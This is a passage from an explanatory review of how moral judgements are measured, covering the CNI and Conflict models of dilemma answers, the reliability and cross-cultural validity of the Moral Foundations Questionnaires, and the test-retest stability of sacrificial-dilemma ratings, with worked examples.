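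Accepting more sacrifices correlated negatively with identification with humanity (−.10) and the donation (−.12), and positively with psychopathy (.22) and with agreeing that an action is irrational unless it serves one's own interests (.16). Controlling for psychopathy brought the first two correlations closer to zero (−.05 and −.07) but did not make them positive, so a callous minority does not seem to be hiding a positive link among everyone else.

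Bad measures can also produce a null result. A single question about imaginary money is a crude test of generosity, but the answers correlated .27 with identification with humanity, so both measures seem to capture something that the dilemmas don't. The sample was also large enough to make the null result informative. Allowing for sampling error, the data are consistent with a true correlation between accepting the sacrifice and identifying with humanity of only about −.21 to .02.

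Kahane and colleagues conclude that a calculating, egoistic and broadly amoral outlook often drives these judgements. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the absence of a link, because a correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. But they also found that participants accepted more sacrifices when they themselves would benefit too, which should make no difference to an impartial judge. *Sidetracked by trolleys* reviews similar findings, in which answers depend on whether the people involved are foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives.

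### Harming some and helping all

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett et al., 2017) argues that psychologists had been studying only the less important half of utilitarianism. That half permits instrumental harm, which means harming or even killing innocent people when that produces the best result. The other half demands impartial beneficence, which means weighing everyone's well-being equally, however distant they are, and making large personal sacrifices for their sake. The philosopher Peter Singer defends both. In 2017, activists angry about his support for the infanticide of severely disabled babies stopped him from addressing a university effective charity club that his arguments for giving had inspired.

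Trolley cases test attitudes to instrumental harm. Pushing the stranger involves no self-sacrifice, and all six potential victims are equally near and equally unknown to the person deciding. The cases are therefore a poor test of utilitarianism as a whole, which is unsurprising because philosophers introduced them to work out problems within deontological ethics.

Kahane and colleagues developed an alternative, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire of short statements that scores instrumental harm and impartial beneficence separately. The two scores were independent in the general population. Empathic concern, identification with humanity and concern for future generations were associated with higher scores for beneficence and lower scores for harm. Psychopathic traits were associated with accepting instrumental harm, and religiosity was associated with beneficence. Among moral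 philosophers, however, the two scores were closely associated, presumably because many of them have accepted or rejected a theory that ties the two together. Most people have no such theory, so their willingness to push the stranger poorly predicts what they think the rich owe the poor.

A trolley battery might still measure attitudes to instrumental harm quite well, in which case its main problem would be its name. But its scope is narrow. Kahane and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no association between accepting sacrifices and approving of lies that do more good than harm. The questionnaire has a different weakness. It asks people what they agree with, and Kahane and colleagues themselves point out that people often endorse a general principle but reject what it implies in a particular case.

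### Separating the causes

Other psychologists kept the dilemmas but varied whether the sacrifice saved more people. If Ruth accepts a sacrifice because it saves more people, she should reject it when it doesn't. Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, tests this with two versions of each dilemma.

In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer give the example of a doctor who can make a vaccine for a contagious disease only by infecting 100 people, who will certainly die. In one version the vaccine saves about 500 lives, so the consequences favour using it while the rule against killing forbids it. In another it saves only about 100, so there is no net gain, and both the consequences and the rule are reasons to refuse.

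The model assumes that consequences decide Ruth's answer with probability U. If they don't, the rule against harm decides it with probability D. If neither does, she accepts. This gives two equations:

proportion refused when 100 are saved = U + (1 − U) × D

proportion refused when 500 are saved = (1 − U) × D

U is the proportion of sacrifices a person refuses when they gain nothing, minus the proportion they refuse when the sacrifice saves more people. Suppose Ruth judges ten dilemmas of each type and refuses nine sacrifices that gain nothing and five that save more people. Her U is .9 − .5 = .4, and her D is .5 / (1 − .4) = .83. Sam refuses five of each. The conventional score rates him and Ruth as equally utilitarian, because both accept half of the sacrifices that save more people. But Sam's U is zero, because he refuses just as often when the sacrifice saves more people as when it gains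 nothing.

The two versions still can't distinguish Omar's taste for acting from indifference to the rule against killing, because following the rule means doing nothing in both. For the same reason, a person who is reluctant to do anything will look principled. The CNI model, which Gawronski and four colleagues published in 2017, adds two versions to deal with this. In these, someone else already plans to use the vaccine and the doctor can veto it, so following the rule means acting.

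The model is a tree with three steps. With probability C, consequences decide the answer. If they do not, the moral norm decides it with probability N. If neither does, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. Adding up the branches that end in action gives one equation for each version:

| Question | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting | Ruth acts |
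|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the vaccine, which saves 500? | using it | not using it | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 5 times in 10 |
| Use the vaccine, which saves 100? | not using it | not using it | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 1 time in 10 |
| Veto the vaccine, which saves 100? | a veto | a veto | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 8 times in 10 |
| Veto the vaccine, which saves 500? | no veto | a veto | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 4 times in 10 |

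The equations for using the vaccine differ only by C, so Ruth's C is .5 − .1 = .4. The two veto equations also give .8 − .4 = .4. The last row and the second differ by (1 − C) × N, which is .3, so N is .3 / .6 = .5. The remaining 30 per cent of her answers depend on neither consequences nor norms. She acts in a third of those, so I is .67, a mild preference for doing nothing. Her D of .83 therefore reflected both respect for the norm and reluctance to act.

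Ruth's made-up answers fit the equations exactly. Real answers rarely do, so researchers estimate C, N and I with the same kind of search that finds the weights in a Bradley-Terry model. Forty answers are too few to estimate one person's parameters precisely. If Ruth's answers are independent of one another, sampling error alone leaves her C anywhere between about .13 and .67. Researchers often estimate everyone's parameters together, which makes the individual estimates more stable by pulling them towards the group average.

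Gawronski, Ng and Dale report in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments* that people high in psychopathy tend to have lower values of C, N and I. They accept more sacrifices in the standard version because they are less sensitive to the norm and more willing to act. The conventional score therefore makes them look more utilitarian than others, but they are less so, because they are less sensitive to whether the sacrifice does any good.

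Careless answering could produce some of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will have C and N near zero and I near .5, which is below average because most people lean towards inaction. Random clicks on a psychopathy questionnaire give a score near the middle of the scale, which is probably higher than most people's. In the first experiment by Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, with 486 participants, psychopathy correlated −.44 with C, −.67 with N and −.70 with I, and people who scored high on it also tended to finish faster. The researchers had already excluded people who failed a simple comprehension check or finished unusually quickly, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

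### What do N and I stand for?

In 2020 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin rejected the CNI model as a way of studying moral dilemmas. Much of their critique concerns the veto versions. The model assumes that the norm against killing is as strong as the norm to prevent someone else from killing, but people usually consider it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. A doctor who vetoes a colleague's or superior's plan may also hurt that person's feelings, provoke retaliation or weaken the lines of authority. A respondent might decline to veto for any of these reasons, and the model would count this as weaker sensitivity to norms.

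Baron and Goodwin also ran two studies in which they asked participants whether a rule favoured one of the options. Many named rules that conflicted with the ones the model assumes. When consequences and norms favoured the same option, participants often chose the other one, which suggests that they were reading the scenarios differently from the researchers. Baron and Goodwin also argued that a bias against action helps to explain deontological answers, as in the maxim "first, do no harm". If so, measuring N separately from I leaves out part of what makes people deontological.

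In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) conceded that a high I may reflect an aversion to causing harm and that some of their labels were misleading. But they maintained that N and I describe different behaviour, since only people with a high N intervene when a norm requires it. Their best evidence is that one experimental change can move the two in opposite directions. For example, making a dilemma involve the participant personally lowers N and raises I. They also objected that Baron and Goodwin's reanalyses, which seemed to show inconsistent findings, had not used the CNI model, and that proper analyses gave consistent results.

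As for the rules that participants named, Gawronski and colleagues replied that N describes how answers change between versions and does not require anyone to think consciously about a norm. This defence is fair, but it makes the score less useful. A researcher can report that Ruth's answers depend on whether the killing is her own act or someone else's plan, but would need to know why they change to conclude that she gives priority to moral rules. Baron and Goodwin have listed several other possible reasons. An experimenter comparing two groups may not need to know the reason, but anyone who wants to treat N as an attribute of Ruth does.

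### Letting people skip

The dispute over the veto versions is partly about a factual question, whether N is the same in both kinds of dilemma. The usual four proportions can't settle it, because they are only enough to estimate three parameters and make one check. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer obtained more data by letting participants skip a dilemma when they were undecided. With three possible answers, each of the four versions gives two independent proportions. The resulting eight are enough to estimate four values of C, two of N, one of I and a new parameter, S, for skipping.

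In both of their experiments, with 486 and 1,040 participants, this larger model predicted answers better than one that forced C and N to be the same everywhere. N differed between the two kinds of dilemma, but in the opposite direction from what Baron and Goodwin's argument implies. In the first experiment, it was about .16 higher in the veto versions. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer speculate that offering people a veto hints that something is wrong with the plan. C was close to zero when consequences favoured letting the plan go ahead. The consequentialist answer then required participants to judge that a veto was *not* acceptable, and the double negative may have discouraged them from giving it.

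So the assumption is false, but it had little effect on the results in these data. Average parameters and their correlations with psychopathy looked roughly the same whether or not the model allowed C and N to vary. A researcher who offers only two response options cannot check whether the same holds for her own data.

In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) raise the deeper objection that no respondent in the CNI tree is ever torn between consequences and norms, because norms can affect an answer only if consequences have not already decided it. Their Conflict model adds a step for dilemmas in which the two disagree. The respondent may detect the conflict, and if she does, she either resolves it or skips the dilemma. When she resolves it, consequences win with probability C / (C + N). With Ruth's values, that would be .4 / .9, or .44.

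In an experiment with 1,013 people, participants rated themselves about two points more torn on a seven-point scale when consequences and norms disagreed than when they agreed. In another experiment, 297 people had to choose and 308 could also skip. Those who could skip were more confident in the choices they made, which suggests that the usual format makes people answer when they would rather abstain. The CNI model did not reproduce the average answers of the group that had to choose, while the Conflict model reproduced those of the group that could skip.

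The comparison between the models is not decisive, because the Conflict model has many more parameters and the researchers fitted the two models to different people's answers. Gawronski and colleagues could also reply that a model of behaviour need not represent feelings. The Conflict model describes a population better than it ranks the people in it. It did not fully capture how much people's answers varied, and its estimates of how readily each person detects conflict correlated only .34 in one group and .13 in another with a measure based on how torn the same people reported feeling.

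The 2026 paper also shows that a single utilitarian score can hide the principles behind people's answers. In its first experiment, 787 people read about invented participants who had given opposite answers and criticised each other, and decided whose work deserved approval. A statistical analysis sorted the 787 people into four groups. About 54 per cent sided with those who rejected every sacrifice, and 22 per cent with those who accepted them. Another 10 per cent accepted a death as a side effect of saving others but not as the means, a distinction known as the doctrine of double effect. The remaining 14 per cent had no strong preference about sacrifices but thought people were obliged to help distant strangers at their own expense. A conventional score would place the double-effect group halfway between the two largest groups, as if its members were undecided, although they follow a definite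 principle.

These results support a middle position in the argument about antisocial motives. Among people who sided with the sacrifices, those higher in psychopathy had lower values of C, so callousness does not seem to explain why people respond to the number of lives. Yet people who sided with the sacrifices did not generally think it obligatory to help strangers when doing so is a heavy burden. In a 2018 reply to Kahane, Conway and colleagues similarly proposed that people who accept sacrifices may have a real moral concern for saving more lives that does not extend far beyond the emergency in front of them.

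### Are the scenarios too artificial?

All these models assume that participants accept the scenarios as described, but they may not. Bauman and colleagues objected in 2014 that trolley cases amuse people, and Schein objected in 2020 that such scenarios strip away context. Körner and colleagues found in 2019 that implausible scenarios can distort answers, which gives some experimental support to the concern about realism. For example, participants may refuse to push a stranger in front of a trolley because they doubt his body would stop it, rather than for a moral reason.

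Defenders of artificial cases usually argue that they isolate a cause. It would be hard to tell from hospital records whether doctors object more to killing as a means than to killing as a side effect, because real cases also differ in the patients' chances, the law and the family's wishes. An experimenter can keep these factors constant. But the classic pair of trolley cases isolates a cause imperfectly, because pushing the stranger both uses his death as a means and requires physical contact. Either feature could explain why people refuse.

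Better control usually means removing more context. For the Conflict experiments, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer set five lives against one in every scenario and dropped scenarios with guilty victims or relatives. In the original scenarios, the participant could veto a plan made by a colleague or superior. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer replaced that person with an assistant who was only trying to carry out the participant's wishes. This change answered one of Baron and Goodwin's objections by removing the hospital politics, which was among the more realistic features of the original scenarios.

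Stripping detail from the dilemmas helps an experimenter test whether a feature affects answers when everything else is equal, but it is less suited to finding out how much weight Ruth would give that feature on a ward, where she has a superior to answer to and a family waiting outside. Her answers to the stripped-down cases might carry over, but the only way to find out is to restore those details and see whether the people who accepted the most sacrifices still accept the most.

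## Moral foundations questionnaires as a rival measure

Instead of making people choose between values, researchers can ask them how much they care about each one. Psychologists have mostly done this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which gives a person separate scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It is the best-known profile of individual moral values, and *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt et al., 2023) counts hundreds of studies that have used it. Researchers often check dilemma scores against rating scales like these, but a weak correlation is evidence against the dilemmas only if the questionnaire is itself a good measure of moral priorities.

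### Rating values and trading them

Ruth can give both care and fairness the top mark without having to say which she would sacrifice for the other. Many people rate several foundations highly in this way. In Egypt, respondents to the revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, averaged between 4.18 and 4.42 out of 5 on five of its six scales. They evidently take morality seriously, but we learn very little about what they would do if loyalty required them to neglect someone who was suffering.

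One advantage of ratings is that they can, in principle, show that one person cares more than another about every moral value, which forced choices that produce ipsative scores cannot do. But people also differ in how they use a rating scale. Japanese respondents averaged between 2.27 and 3.14 on all six scales, which may mean that they care less than Egyptians about every moral value or that they avoid the top of the scale.

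Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by subtracting one rating from another. In a plan for testing a German version of the MFQ-2, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, propose a priority score for each person:

priority score = average of care and equality − average of the other four scales

The subtraction gives about −0.3 for Egypt and −0.1 for Japan when applied to the national averages. The two countries differ by more than a point on most of the scales but hardly differ in priorities. However, the subtraction assumes that a respondent values one point of care as much as one point of loyalty, though she never said so. A dilemma in which she must give up one for the other tests this assumption directly.

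### The theory and the questions

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that people judge right and wrong by quick intuition and usually find their reasons afterwards. The intuitions belong to a few evolved "foundations", on which cultures build different moralities. Care and fairness are called the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on the other three.

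The MFQ has 30 scored questions, plus two that check whether the respondent is paying attention. Half of the scored questions ask how relevant a consideration is when the respondent decides whether something is right or wrong, such as "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". The other half are statements to agree or disagree with, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Ruth answers each question on a six-point scale, and her score for a foundation is the average of her six answers for it, three of each type.

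The relevance questions require Ruth to describe her own moral thinking without a case in front of her, which James Rest would have distrusted. The statements ask for her opinions, and some are plainly political. One fairness item says that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. A scrupulously fair businessman who believes in inheritance would score lower on fairness for disagreeing with it.

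A high foundation score may not indicate a *moral* value. *Values in Context* (2025) compared people's foundation scores with their attitudes on four issues and with how far they saw those attitudes as moral. The scores seemed to predict which side people took better than they predicted whether people saw the issue as moral. The study suggests that some foundations, such as authority, may reflect respect for convention rather than moral values.

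### How many things does it measure?

Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying attributes could explain which answers go together. If concern for purity is one such attribute, people who endorse one purity item should tend to endorse the others, and purity items should correlate more strongly with each other than with loyalty items. An exploratory analysis derives groups of items from the correlations alone. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies the groups in advance and checks how well they reproduce the correlations in the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 0 if the model does no better than assuming that all the items are unrelated and 1 if the fit is perfect. Researchers usually want at least .90 and prefer .95.

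The original questionnaire's items usually don't group as intended. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, gave it to 428 British people, along with nine extra items about liberty. Their exploratory analysis produced three usable groups of items, which they called traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Traditionalism combined items about authority and purity with patriotic ones. The item about rich children was most strongly, and negatively, related to traditionalism. It was not grouped with compassion, where one might expect a fairness item to go.

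Harper and Rhodes make a stronger case against the five-foundation model than for their own three-group model. In a second sample of 322 people, the five-foundation model had a CFI of .73 and the three-group model had a CFI of .87. This comparison favors the three-group model because Harper and Rhodes had first dropped several items that fitted badly, and its CFI before then was .77. The liberty scale was also unreliable, with an alpha of .54.

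In that second sample, loyalty and authority scores correlated .73, with reliabilities of .74 and .79. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation to about .95. The corrected figure for care and fairness is about .93. Some of this agreement may come from the shared format, but in these data the questionnaire could barely distinguish loyalty from authority, or care from fairness.

This makes it a poor instrument for measuring priorities between neighbouring values. If two scores vary about equally between people, the reliability of the difference between them is:

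(average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

The difference between a person's care and fairness scores has a reliability of (.635 − .59) / .41, or about .11. Alpha tends to underestimate reliability, but a more generous estimate only raises the result to about .2. So if Ruth scores higher on care than on fairness and Omar the reverse, the difference between them is probably mostly error. Care and loyalty correlate at only .18, and the same calculation gives about .63 for them. The questionnaire can therefore give some indication of whether a person puts compassion before the group, but almost none of whether she puts it before fairness.

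Part of the poor fit comes from the two question types. People who give high relevance ratings on one foundation tend to give them on the others, regardless of content. In *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023), which used five samples totalling 464,229 people, a model that allowed for the two types fitted much better. *Remapping the foundations of morality* tested the existing models on 2,271 people and found that none fitted adequately. The replacement model it proposed had seven domains, a general moral factor and a "tilt" towards the political left or right, and it held up in four further samples with 9,225 people. These results partly support the theory, since several distinct moral concerns remain after the other influences are separated out. But most researchers average six answers, and that average still mixes the foundation with the question type, the general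 moral factor and the respondent's politics.

### Does a score mean the same thing everywhere?

One of the MFQ's loyalty items is "I am proud of my country's history". A German may well rate it lower than an equally loyal American would, because of what German history contains. If researchers then compare national averages, Germans will seem less loyal, even though the difference comes from the item.

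Researchers look for such problems by testing measurement invariance in three steps. They compare populations to see whether the items form the same groups, then whether each item is equally closely tied to its attribute, and finally whether people with the same level of the attribute give the same answer on average. The German example fails the last step, so comparing average scores between populations is unsafe, though the score could still rank Germans well against one another.

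Iurino and Saucier tested the 20-item version of the MFQ across 27 countries, but their analysis failed at the first step, when they fitted the five-foundation model separately in nine countries. In every one, the model implied a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the model contains more attributes than the data can support. The short form and the fixed order of the questions may have contributed. The samples probably did not cause the problem, because two other questionnaires did better with the same respondents.

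In the questionnaire's defense, Doğruyol and colleagues found in 2019 that the five-foundation model fitted both Western and non-Western samples well and beat a two-foundation model, although the strength of the link between items and their foundations differed between the two groups. Harper and Rhodes also cite work by Brandt, He and Bender, whose data suggest that the lack of invariance does not change the conclusions about ideological differences. This supports comparing liberals with conservatives, but not comparing countries' averages.

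### The revised questionnaire

Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and other developers of the original questionnaire, responded with the MFQ-2. They dropped the relevance questions and wrote 116 new statements, which they tested in several countries and cut to 36. They also split fairness into two foundations, and a person can value both or neither. Equality means equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality means that people receive what they deserve for their effort or merit.

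In samples from 19 countries, with 3,902 people, the two scores had an average correlation of only .21, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. The old fairness scale had combined two values that are only weakly related and about which people in politics often disagree. Average reliabilities for the new scales ranged from .82 to .90. In a flexible model, which let each item relate to more than one foundation, the CFI was .98. In the stricter type of model that critics had applied to the original, it was .896, just under the usual minimum but far above the original's .73. Five of the six scales met the researchers' standard for comparing countries. Purity did not, because 39.5 per cent of the values that link a person's level of purity to her average answer differed between countries, above the limit of 25 per cent.

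Some of the new scales are narrower than their names suggest. The three items most closely tied to the loyalty scale all concern loyalty to one's country, while an item about loyalty within a sports team is more closely tied to authority. The purity scale depends mainly on items about chastity and virginity. Three of the six equality items say, in slightly different words, that everyone should have about the same income or wealth. Repeating an item in this way raises reliability, but it doesn't help show that someone who wants equal incomes also wants kidney patients to have equal chances.

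All 36 items are also worded so that agreement raises the score, so anyone who tends to agree with statements scores higher on every scale. This tendency seems to explain some of the correlations in the validation study. A preference for distributing rewards by merit correlated with proportionality (.50), as expected, but almost as strongly with purity (.47) and equality (.42), although equality is supposed to be the rival principle. Psychopathy correlated negatively with care, as expected, but positively with equality (.32) and purity (.43). People high in psychopathy may really value equality and purity more, but a tendency to agree with statements seems a more likely explanation.

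Independent tests have mostly confirmed the six scales. A study of 1,099 people in Turkey found an excellent fit. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* reanalysed answers from more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana. It found that the six foundations were robust, but found little support for grouping them into individualizing and binding. Atari and colleagues had found a two-part division in only three of their countries. According to Musa and colleagues, researchers have also validated the questionnaire in Poland and Italy, though the Italian version failed the test for comparing men's and women's averages. Zakharin and Bates found that British and American answers fitted better when loyalty to country and loyalty to one's group were separate scales. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, the evidence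 for the original questionnaire's structure outside the West is limited, and the evidence for the revised version's structure is better.

Most of these tests check whether the items form the right groups. They are useful for comparing people within a country, and sometimes between countries, but they do not show that someone with a high loyalty score would give up anything for loyalty.

### Do foundations cause politics?

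Moral foundations theory became popular largely because it seemed to explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. But questionnaire scores would correlate with politics in the same way if people chose a political side first and then adopted its moral language. In that case, a person's score could change when their party's positions change.

Researchers use panel studies, which question the same people two or more times, to test whether moral foundations shape politics or the other way around. If foundations shape politics, a person's foundation scores should predict later changes in her politics. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2017 that foundation scores varied a good deal over time and that these changes explained little of the change in political attitudes. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith made a stronger claim in 2019, quoted by Harper and Rhodes, that foundations are "more likely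 a product of political orientations rather than the reverse".

An unreliable questionnaire can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose that nobody's morality or politics changes, and that the true scores correlate .60. The foundation score has a reliability of .65, and the measure of politics has a reliability of .90. A researcher predicts people's later foundation scores from their earlier foundation scores and earlier politics. Politics gets a weight of .20, because the earlier foundation scores contain a lot of error and politics provides some of the missing information. In the reverse direction, foundations get a weight of only .06 in predicting later politics. Politics appears to shape morality, although neither has affected the other. The low reliability would also make the foundation scores look unstable. A panel study's conclusion deserves much more trust if the study corrects for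 measurement error.

Experiments by Voelkel and Brandt provide evidence that does not depend on this correction. They changed the groups in the questions, and liberals endorsed loyalty at high rates when asked about a labour union instead of the country. So the loyalty scale partly measures which groups a person is loyal to. Someone who is fiercely loyal to her union but cares little about patriotism will probably get a low score for loyalty.

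Defenders can answer that the theory never claimed foundations were independent of politics, since it holds that culture builds on innate intuitions, and a political movement is a kind of culture. Atari and colleagues also cite Koleva and colleagues, who found in 2012 that foundation scores predicted positions on "culture war" issues even after controlling for ideology, religious attendance and interest in politics. The scores therefore reflect more than a position on the left-right scale. But this doesn't show which comes first, because someone could form a view on abortion or gay marriage before her broader moral opinions. The influence probably runs both ways, and the original questionnaire is too imprecise to measure how much runs in each direction.

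### Concrete acts and other theories

Scenarios can replace abstract statements without forcing a choice, but they reintroduce confounded causes. Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that the impure acts in psychologists' scenarios were also weirder and less severe than the harmful acts they were compared with. Weirdness or severity could therefore explain any difference in how people judge the two kinds of act, without a separate purity foundation. The objection also applies to dilemmas. If a battery measures loyalty with strange cases and fairness with familiar ones, a preference for familiar cases will look like a preference for fairness.

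Scott Clifford and colleagues published the moral foundations vignettes, a more controlled set of items, in the same year. Each vignette briefly describes someone violating one foundation and, as far as possible, no others, and respondents rate how wrong the act is. The researchers kept the sentences similar in structure and complexity and checked that readers assigned each act to the intended foundation. This makes the vignettes more specific than the MFQ's general statements, but they still measure condemnation of a single violation. Ruth can condemn both disloyalty and cruelty without revealing which she would avoid if she could avoid only one.

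The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire is based on a different theory, proposed by Oliver Curry and colleagues, that morality evolved to solve problems of cooperation. It scores seven values: helping family, loyalty to the group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fair division and respect for property. It has no scale for purity. It also has none for care, because Curry regards care as part of other values, such as family and group loyalty. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* (Nejat and Hazrati, 2025) found reliabilities above .70 for the relevance questions. In the Turkish study, the MFQ-2 explained more of the variation in other questionnaires, but the cooperation questionnaire better predicted what people did with money in games.

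The two questionnaires can give different results for the same person without either being wrong. If Ruth gives her last savings to a stranger's child, she is likely to score high on care on the MFQ, but Curry's questionnaire has no obvious category for what she did. A developer profiling Ruth's values has to decide which theory is right, or at least which values matter for the task, before choosing a questionnaire.

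### Agreement about the same person

Atari and colleagues gave 1,410 people both the old and the new MFQ. The table compares each original scale with its successor and with the closest of the other new scales.

| Original scale | Correlation with its successor | Closest other new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Care | .57 | Equality, .25 |
| Fairness | .33 (equality), .20 (proportionality) | Care, .45 |
| Loyalty | .70 | Authority and purity, .64 |
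| Authority | .70 | Loyalty, .67 |
| Purity | .76 | Authority, .63 |

The old and new purity scales agree well, given that their items differ. For care, the correlation is .57. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that about 69 per cent of people in the top half on the old scale would also be in the top half on the new one, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Old fairness scores correlate more strongly with new care scores than with scores on either of the new fairness scales. Old authority scores predict new loyalty scores almost as well as they predict new authority scores, so the improved questionnaire has not fully separated the binding foundations.

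These two questionnaires share a theory, a rating format and some of the same developers, so a dilemma battery is unlikely to agree with either of them more closely than they agree with each other. The two methods overlap somewhat. Crone and Laham reported in 2015 that foundation scores predict answers to sacrificial dilemmas, and *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found the two kinds of judgement about equally stable. But if a fairness score from kidney dilemmas correlated .30 with the MFQ's fairness scale, a reviewer might call that a failure of validation, even though the scales that succeeded the MFQ's fairness scale correlate with it at only .33 and .20.

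## Whether people give the same answers again

A weak correlation between two moral measures may only mean that people answer one of them differently from week to week. If Ruth would push a stranger off a footbridge this Monday but not next Monday, one answer from her is a poor guide to her later answers or to anything else. Researchers can check for this by giving the same people the same items again. They then report either how well people kept their rank order or how many individual answers changed. People can keep much the same rank order on a battery even when many of their answers change.

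### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Participants rated whether the character in each story should cause one person's death to save the others, from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make the stories harder to recognise.

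The table counts any change of rating as a shift. A reversal is a shift from one side of the midpoint to the other.

| Dilemma | The sacrifice | Correlation | Shifted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards one | .62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one | .55 | 56% | 20% |
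| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a runaway railroad car | .72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient for his organs | .61 | 30% | 8% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the others can escape | .66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother one's own baby to hide the group from soldiers | .74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | | .66 | 49% | 14% |

Most of these reversals were more than small shifts across the midpoint. They averaged 3.56 points, which is like going from 2 to 5 or 6. The reversals exclude another 5 or 6 per cent of ratings that moved onto the midpoint and a similar share that moved off it.

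The transplant case has the fewest reversals but the second-lowest correlation. This can happen because a correlation depends on differences between people, and if nearly everyone thinks that a surgeon shouldn't kill a patient for his organs, there are few differences to find again at the second sitting. Ruth's next answer would be easier to predict on this dilemma than on the other five, but a researcher who wanted to rank people might drop it from the battery.

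Most of the reversals were spread across the sample rather than concentrated in a few careless participants. If everyone had the same 14 per cent chance of reversing each answer, about 40 per cent of participants would reverse none of the six, 40 per cent would reverse one, and 20 per cent would reverse more. The actual figures were 46, 33 and 21 per cent, so some people were a little steadier than others. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check, so a less carefully screened survey might well include a careless minority.

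### Did they change their minds?

A changed answer may reflect a change of mind rather than an error. Ruth might have discussed the footbridge with a friend and been persuaded by a good argument. Her second answer would then be the better guide to what she thinks. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third sitting, again after 6 to 8 days, partly to see how often this had happened. The final sample had 241 people. Answers were slightly steadier this time, with an average correlation of .74 between the second and third sittings and reversals in 12 per cent of cases.

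Participants who had reversed an answer between the first two sittings had about five times the odds of changing it at the next sitting as participants who had kept theirs. This suggests that they had not changed their minds for good reasons, since their new answers should then have lasted. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who are undecided about a dilemma tend to change their answer both times, and they could easily hide a smaller group who changed once and kept their new answer.

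The direction of the changes is more informative. Analysing the same three sittings, Rehren found that for each point a rating moved between one pair of sittings, it tended to move about 0.39 points the opposite way between the other pair. To see what that means, suppose each rating is a fixed opinion plus a fresh random error every week:

first change = error in week 2 − error in week 1

second change = error in week 3 − error in week 2

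The week 2 error appears in both changes with opposite signs, so the covariance of the two changes is minus the variance of one error. Each change has twice that variance, so the slope is exactly −.5. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the next one, the slope would be zero. On this simple model, a slope of −.39 means that about 78 per cent of the variance in week-to-week changes was temporary and about 22 per cent was lasting.

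Participants' own reports support the same conclusion. Nearly half had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sittings, but only 16 per cent said that this had changed their mind about any of them. Those people accounted for about 19 per cent of the reversals, barely more than their share of the sample. Scores for open-minded thinking didn't predict who would reverse, and two other tests of reflective thinking predicted it very weakly and in opposite directions. Participants didn't simply become surer of their answers either. When they changed a rating but stayed on the same side, the new rating was more extreme only 45 per cent of the time.

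None of these tests is strong alone, and people are often wrong about why they answered as they did. But changes of mind seem to explain perhaps a fifth of the reversals, and they would have to explain most of them for single answers to be reliable.

### Why averages are steadier

Helzer and colleagues ran a similar study in 2017. Participants said yes or no to five sacrifices, and again at least eight days later. The test-retest correlation was .66, the same as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's figure, and the later paper describes this as a replication. But Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average across the five answers, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the answers to each dilemma separately and then averaged the six correlations.

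The difference matters because averaging removes error. If Ruth's answers share an attribute, adding up five of them multiplies the attribute's contribution by five and its variance by 25. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only fivefold. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of one item and k is the number of items:

reliability of k items = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

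A reliability of .66 for five dilemmas implies an r of only about .28. At that r, a battery would need 11 such dilemmas to reach a reliability of .80 and 24 to reach .90. The first six extra dilemmas therefore raise reliability more than the next thirteen do.

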